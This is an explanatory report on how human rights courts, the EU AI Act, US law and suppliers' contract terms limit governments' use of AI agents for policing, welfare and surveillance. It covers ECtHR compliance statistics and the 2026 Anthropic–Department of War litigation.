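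The Court gives priority to "impact" cases, which raise important new issues. It has cut the average time it takes to handle one from 64 months to 28 and aims to reach 18, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026). The first complaint about a government's AI agent would be a natural candidate for priority. The Court's overall backlog fell to 53,450 applications at the end of 2025, the lowest for 20 years, but had risen to 59,800 by 31 October 2026, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026). New applications in the first ten months of 2026 were up 22% on the same period of 2025.

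Suppose police search a man's home in March 2027 because an AI agent listed him as a suspect. If his case takes three years in the national courts, he has until July 2030 to apply to Strasbourg. If the Court treats it as an impact case and takes the current average time, he gets a judgment in November 2032, by which time the police could have changed the agent's model ten times.

### What a judgment orders

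The Strasbourg court rules on whether a government violated the ECHR and often awards money, but it does not strike down statutes or switch off computer systems. Article 46 of the ECHR obliges the state to comply with the judgment. This can mean paying the award, putting right what happened to the applicant (for example by deleting a police file), and preventing similar violations, often by changing the law. The state mostly chooses how to comply, although the Court sometimes recommends particular steps.

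The Committee of Ministers, not the Court, supervises compliance. Its members are the foreign ministers of the 46 member states, usually represented by their ambassadors, and they review one another's progress. The government that lost submits a plan, and later a report on what it has done. Campaign groups can submit their own evidence. The Committee examines the most serious cases at quarterly meetings, and closes a case when it considers the measures sufficient.

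In Britain, the department responsible for the problem also has to fix it, while the Ministry of Justice provides "light-touch coordination", according to its *Responding to human rights judgments*. If Britain lost a case about a police AI agent, the Home Office would probably draft the plan for complying. Compliance can be slow even when a case concerns one man's records. Britain lost *Catt*, a case about police data on a peaceful protester, in January 2019 and was still reporting on its compliance in April 2025 (UK government, *Communication from the United Kingdom concerning the case of Catt*, 2025).

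The best measure of compliance is the number of "leading" cases, which reveal a new problem that the state has to fix for everyone. The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026) counts 1,162 leading cases still open against member states at the end of 2025, slightly more than at the end of 2024. Of these, 526 had been open for more than five years. The Committee closed 194 leading cases in 2025, up from 161 the year before.

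A case may still be open when the government has almost completed a reform. Most member states pay awards on time. The worst problems are concentrated in a few countries. Azerbaijan, which has 397 open cases, sent the Committee nothing between 18 March 2025 and the end of the year.

The Committee has little leverage over a government that refuses to obey a judgment. It can vote by a two-thirds majority to ask the Court to rule that a state has failed to comply. It did this in the case of Osman Kavala, a Turkish philanthropist whose release the Court had called for in 2019, and in 2022 the Court ruled that Türkiye had not complied. Kavala was still in prison at the end of 2025, although the Committee had discussed his case at every regular meeting that year. The remaining sanction is expulsion from the Council of Europe, which would also end the Court's protection of everyone else in the country.

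### What changed after *Big Brother Watch*

The Committee ended its supervision of *Big Brother Watch* in December 2024, three and a half years after the judgment. The Council of Europe's *United Kingdom*, its notice on the closure, lists the changes that satisfied it:

- A senior judge must approve a minister's warrant for bulk interception, and the application must specify every purpose for which analysts may examine the material.
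- If an analyst wants to search for an identifiable person whom nobody has approved before, an "approver" must confirm that this is necessary and proportionate.
- The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the independent supervisor of British surveillance, must approve searches intended to find confidential journalistic material or identify a source.
- Requests for communications data need independent authorisation and, for some data, a link to serious crime.

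The Strasbourg judgment caused only some of these changes. Parliament introduced the requirement for a judge's approval in 2016, and ministers tightened the rules on communications data in 2018 to comply with a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice. The clearest result of the Strasbourg judgment is the protection for journalists, which the government added by an order in 2024. The approver rule also directly addresses one of the Strasbourg court's criticisms.

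Privacy International reports that Britain later admitted, in a settlement with two other applicants, that the old regime had violated Articles 8 and 10. This shows that a judgment can help people who were not part of the case.

### Why nothing followed *Glukhin*

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the ECHR on 16 September. The European Court of Human Rights can still decide complaints about what Russia did before that date, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022), and Russia still has a legal duty to comply. The Court could therefore rule for Glukhin in July 2023. But under a law the Russian parliament passed in June 2022, the authorities do not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, which includes *Glukhin*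 because it became final in October 2023.

Russia has stopped communicating with the Committee of Ministers about judgments. The Committee has closed no Russian cases since the start of 2023, and 3,025 were open at the end of 2025. Russia owes more than €3 billion in awards and interest, including awards to other states.

Anyone whom Moscow's cameras identified after 16 September 2022 cannot complain about it to the European Court of Human Rights. Russians can still complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, but it has a long backlog and cannot force a government to comply. OVD-Info brings facial recognition cases in Russian courts.

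The ECHR changed Russian law before Russia's expulsion. The Council of Europe describes the treaty's effect in that period as undeniably positive, and has published a table of human rights problems that the Committee of Ministers considered resolved by then. But this also shows how much the treaty's effect depended on Russia's willingness to take part.

### Pressure on the Court

In May 2025 the leaders of nine EU countries, led by Denmark and Italy, published a letter complaining that the Court's interpretation of the ECHR limited their ability to expel foreign criminals. Justice ministers met in Strasbourg that December and called for a common approach to migration, and on 15 May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 member states adopted a declaration in Chișinău (Kanstinger 2026, *Committee of Ministers*).

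The political declaration on the ECHR adopted by the foreign ministers of Council of Europe member states supports the treaty and the Court's independence. It also stresses that states have the main responsibility for applying the treaty, with the Court as a safeguard, and that they have an "undeniable sovereign right" to control who enters and stays (Council of Europe, *Außenminister der Mitgliedsstaaten des Europarates verabschieden eine politische Erklärung zur Europäischen Menschenrechtskonvention*). It discusses Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, Article 8, and "return hubs" in other countries for rejected migrants.

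The Chișinău Declaration does not bind the judges of the European Court of Human Rights but encourages them to follow it, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court*. Stephanie Needleman of the British legal charity JUSTICE notes in *The Chișinău Declaration* (2026) that such declarations can still carry significant political weight. They can also have legal effects. After a similar declaration in Brighton in 2012, governments agreed a protocol that added the margin of appreciation to the ECHR's preamble and cut the time limit for applications to four months.

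The declaration would affect government use of AI most directly in immigration control. An immigration authority that used an agent to profile visa applicants could cite it to argue for a wider margin of appreciation under Article 8. The declaration would help a benefits office much less. The dispute is also out of proportion to migration's share of the Court's work, since the Court's president, Mattias Guyomar, said in January 2026 that only about 1.5% of pending cases concerned migration.

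A greater risk to claimants is that a government withdraws from the treaty. The Conservative Party and Reform UK both want Britain to leave the ECHR, which a state can do with six months' notice. The Court could still hear complaints about what happened before the withdrawal took effect, but the government might ignore its judgments, as Russia has since it ceased to be a party.

### Other regional courts

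| | Strasbourg Court | Inter-American Court | African Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| States bound | 46 | About 20 | 34 |
| Access for individuals | Direct | Only through the Inter-American Commission | Direct against about seven states |
| Who supervises compliance | Governments, in the Committee of Ministers | The court itself | The court reports to the African Union |
| Record | 1,162 leading cases open against members | Frequent partial compliance, full compliance much rarer | Full compliance uncommon |
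| Nearest ruling to AI agents | *Glukhin*, on facial recognition | The 2023 Colombian case on intelligence files | None apparent |

The Inter-American Court issues more detailed orders than the Strasbourg Court. It may tell a state to change a law, train officials, publish the judgment and prosecute those responsible. Governments tend to pay compensation more readily than they prosecute anyone. A complaint can spend years with the Inter-American Commission before it reaches the court, so the process is not obviously quicker than Europe's.

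The African Court has less power over governments. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia have withdrawn the declarations that let individuals and campaign groups sue them directly. To sue a state without such a declaration, a claimant has to go through the African Commission, which decided in 2021 to study AI and human rights. Some West Africans can also go to the court of the regional bloc ECOWAS, which accepts human rights complaints from people who have not tried their national courts.

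Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific have no regional human rights court. The Arab League adopted a statute for one in 2014, but the statute is not in force. South-East Asia has a human rights commission, but it does not decide individual complaints. The United States and Canada have not accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. No regional human rights court therefore has jurisdiction over several of the governments most able to build and use AI agents, including those of the United States, China and India.

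### Does most of the effect come earlier?

Defenders of the system can reply that counting Strasbourg judgments misses most of the system's effect, because national judges apply the ECHR first and governments draft laws to avoid losing in court. Marialena Tsirli, registrar of the European Court of Human Rights, writes similarly in the Court's *Overview of the Court's case-law 2025* (2026) that observing the treaty falls "first and foremost to national authorities". On this view, nine years in Strasbourg need not matter much if a court in The Hague can stop SyRI within two years of the lawsuit.

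The French case gives this reply some support. French law changed while the 14 applications were pending, without a Strasbourg judgment. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État ruled that the surveillance regulator's opinions had too little force, because the prime minister could ignore them. Parliament amended the law that July. If the prime minister now authorises surveillance against the regulator's advice, the Conseil d'État must rule within 24 hours, and the surveillance generally cannot start until it has ruled.

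However, the Conseil d'État was applying EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice had interpreted it in *La Quadrature du Net*. EU law also prompted Britain's 2018 rules on communications data. The ECHR had some indirect influence, because the EU's Charter must protect the rights they share at least as strongly as the ECHR does. But a claimant in Norway, Serbia or present-day Britain cannot count on a Court of Justice ruling to have the same effect.

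Governments also leave gaps when they draft laws to avoid losing in court. Britain wrote its 2016 Act while *Big Brother Watch* was pending, but still had to strengthen the protection for journalists eight years later. Italy kept its rules on searching bank accounts until it lost *Ferrieri*. National courts are unlikely to do much to enforce the treaties where judges are not independent.

The reply is therefore strongest in countries such as the Netherlands, where judges can set aside a statute and governments usually obey them. Even there, a ministry drafting rules for an AI agent has no Strasbourg judgment on agents to guide it. Its lawyers have to guess from cases about fingerprints and wiretaps, and a minister who takes the risk will probably have left office before the Strasbourg court rules on it.

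## National law and suppliers' terms where treaties have no direct force

The Strasbourg Court is unlikely to rule on a government's use of an AI agent until years after that use begins, and the United States is not subject to any regional court. A country's ordinary law and the model supplier's terms can still limit what officials do with an agent. EU law is more detailed than US law on this. In the United States, a dispute over one company's terms reached two federal courts in 2026.

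### How the EU carries out the AI Convention

The EU added very little new law when it ratified the AI Convention in May 2026. The draft decision in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) has the EU implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Commission reasoned that the Act already fully harmonises the rules on selling and using AI systems, and that the treaty covers many of the same subjects. Joining the treaty could therefore affect the Act, so the EU alone has the power to join.

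The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the treaty's Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If it can't get them, it will propose that the member states join alongside the EU.

This arrangement helps a benefit claimant in Cologne because the AI Act is an EU regulation, which German judges can apply directly. They probably couldn't do that with a treaty duty to "adopt or maintain measures". But the claimant's protection then depends on which uses the Act covers and when its rules start to apply.

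### Live facial recognition and crime prediction

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in publicly accessible places. It makes exceptions where the use is strictly necessary to:

- find particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
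- locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, national law must allow the use, and a judge or an independent authority must approve it. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. These rules are much stricter than London's, where a police officer approves each deployment. Burglary is not on the list of crimes, so an EU police force could not scan crowds for the warehouse burglars in the earlier example.

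The ban covers only live use. Police who compare a stored picture with a database face a milder rule, which the EU has postponed.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not ban systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. The warehouse search would probably be allowed, because the agent started with vehicles near the burglaries. An agent that read benefits files and social media to list residents who might become burglars would probably be illegal. The word "solely" weakens the ban, because a police force could add an old conviction to each profile and argue that the ban no longer applies.

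### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act does not ban most government uses of AI, but it classifies some as high-risk, including deciding who receives or loses essential benefits, profiling people in criminal investigations, and evaluating the reliability of evidence.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. A benefits office that uses one must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The office must keep any logs it controls for at least six months and tell claimants that the system helps to make decisions about them. A person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

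Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The body sends the results to a regulator, and a summary goes into a public EU database. Police forces don't have to include the summary, and they register only basic details in a part of the database that the public can't see.

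The EU AI Act fits general-purpose AI agents awkwardly because it classifies a system largely by the purpose its supplier intended. If a police force buys an agent meant for office work and uses it to rank suspects, the force can become the system's legal "provider" under Article 25. It would then have all the duties of a supplier, including documenting and testing a model that it did not build and may not be able to inspect.

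### What applies in December 2026

The EU's rules for high-risk AI in policing and welfare were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, that law entered into force on 27 July.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on live identification and on crime prediction from profiling alone | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
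| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images | Applies from December 2026 |
| High-risk duties in policing and welfare, including impact assessments | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the last three dates. The delay affects almost everything that would help the claimant in Cologne. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the suppliers' duties and the impact assessment. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so she probably can't use it yet either.

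The deadline for older systems may be even later. The Act's 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already used comply.

The delay could also leave the EU with a treaty duty to assess risks before its main rules for doing so apply. This will happen if the AI Convention, which needs three more ratifications, enters into force before December 2027. The EU could point to data protection law, which already requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing of personal data. That requirement covers much of what a benefits agent does, but the office usually keeps the assessment internal.

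### Where the Act is stricter than the treaty, and where it is narrower

The Act is stricter than the treaty on bans. It prohibits certain uses throughout the EU, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, while the treaty lets each state decide whether a use is incompatible with human rights. But each member state decides how far it can fine its own public authorities, so a police force that breaks one of these bans may face no fine.

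The Act applies more narrowly to ordinary office work. An agent that summarises witness interviews for detectives is probably not high-risk unless it also profiles people or evaluates evidence, even though a wrong summary could lead to a wrongful charge. The treaty's general duties of transparency and oversight would cover such an agent. But because the EU implements the treaty only through existing EU law, a wrongly charged suspect would have to rely on data protection rules or the ECHR.

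Suppliers can also avoid the high-risk duties by showing that their system performs only a "preparatory" task. That exception never applies if the system profiles people, which in EU law includes automatically evaluating someone's economic situation. An agent that checks whether a household is poor enough for housing benefit is arguably profiling, even if a caseworker signs the decision.

The Act does not apply to an intelligence service's own use of AI for national security. For those uses, Europeans still depend on the ECHR and national law.

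### Anthropic and the US Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

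In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

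Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a deal.

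Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the department had relied on two statutes.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the statute covers | The risk that an "adversary" sabotages or subverts a system | The risk that "any person" manipulates a product to deny its function |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it, which violated free speech | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
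| Result | Set aside this designation and the wider bans | Upheld the exclusion from the department's supply chain, by two votes to one |
| What is still open | The government's appeal against an earlier injunction | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court |

The judges also differed about how much control Anthropic has over its models. Michael had warned that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points seem correct, so Anthropic couldn't suddenly shut down a deployed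 model, but the department would have to keep trusting the company if it wanted newer ones.

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can remain in force. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems, but the government may not enforce the ban on other agencies or on contractors' unrelated business. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the 2018 law targeted sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

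Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to grant it. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would.

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. Anthropic based its claims on the US Constitution and American statutes, not on a human rights treaty.

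### The terms that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War as Anthropic's collapsed. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) publishes the main wording. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. For intelligence work, the contract refers to existing surveillance law.

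After public criticism, the two sides added stronger wording on 2 March that bars the department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it buys from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards on them, and involves staff with security clearances. This could make its terms easier to enforce than Anthropic's, which were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach.

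### What "any lawful use" leaves to the law

A clause that allows any lawful use adds no limits beyond those already in law. For example, it does not restrict a kind of surveillance that Congress has left unrestricted.

Fortune (2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, who points out that US agencies can lawfully buy large amounts of personal data. If they then let AI analyse it, the result may amount to mass surveillance. In the past, an agency could buy millions of location records from data brokers but lacked the staff to study them all. An AI agent could read every record and write a profile of each person, and the purchase would still be lawful.

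The law can also change after the supplier signs. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who consulted a national security law expert, notes that the main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The department can rewrite this directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate".

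OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. This is plausible for the directive, because the contract gives its date, but less convincing for the general clause, which refers only to "applicable law". The post describes OpenAI's reading as highly unusual, though it is based only on published excerpts and does not take account of the 2 March additions, which deal directly with purchased data.

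### Does a treaty make a use unlawful in an American court?

A supplier would probably fail if it argued that "lawful" includes compliance with the ICCPR. The United States has ratified the covenant, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, and the US constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land". But the covenant's main articles are not self-executing, so American courts can't enforce them without a further statute.

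Treaties can still matter indirectly. Under a long-standing rule, American courts should avoid reading an ambiguous statute in a way that violates international law. This rule would help little with government purchases of data, which no statute clearly restricts. Directive 3000.09 also requires people who use autonomous weapons to follow the law of war and applicable treaties, but the department could remove that requirement.

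A supplier could copy a treaty's test into the contract, for example by allowing only surveillance that is necessary and proportionate. The supplier could then rely on those words whatever the treaty's status in American law. The people under surveillance probably couldn't rely on them, because they are not parties to the contract.

The same clause would exclude more uses in Britain because of the Human Rights Act. If a British force signed a contract for "any lawful use", the contract would presumably exclude a search that violated Article 8. In an EU country, such a contract would also exclude the uses that the AI Act bans.

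### Should a company set limits for a government?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business. But he objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the system will be available. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception, but a commander under attack could hardly wait for the company to answer.

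This argument is right about who should decide, and Amodei agreed publicly that the department makes military decisions. But a supplier's refusal is a veto only if the government can't buy a comparable model elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The argument would be much stronger if every leading developer insisted on the same limits.

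Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is true, officials can use the new capability until Congress acts, and the supplier is one of the few parties able to stop them. The purchased-data clause is good evidence for this view, because the department accepted a limit from OpenAI that American law does not clearly impose.

The constitution still applies, so suppliers' terms are not the only effective limit. A company under commercial pressure can drop its terms more easily than Congress can repeal a statute, and the Washington ruling adds to that pressure. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A statute on purchased data would bind the department whichever model it used. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, argued that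 people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies.

Both companies' surveillance terms also protect only Americans. Neither contract prohibits a US agency's AI agent from profiling a woman in Berlin using purchased data, and the US government maintains that the ICCPR doesn't protect her either.
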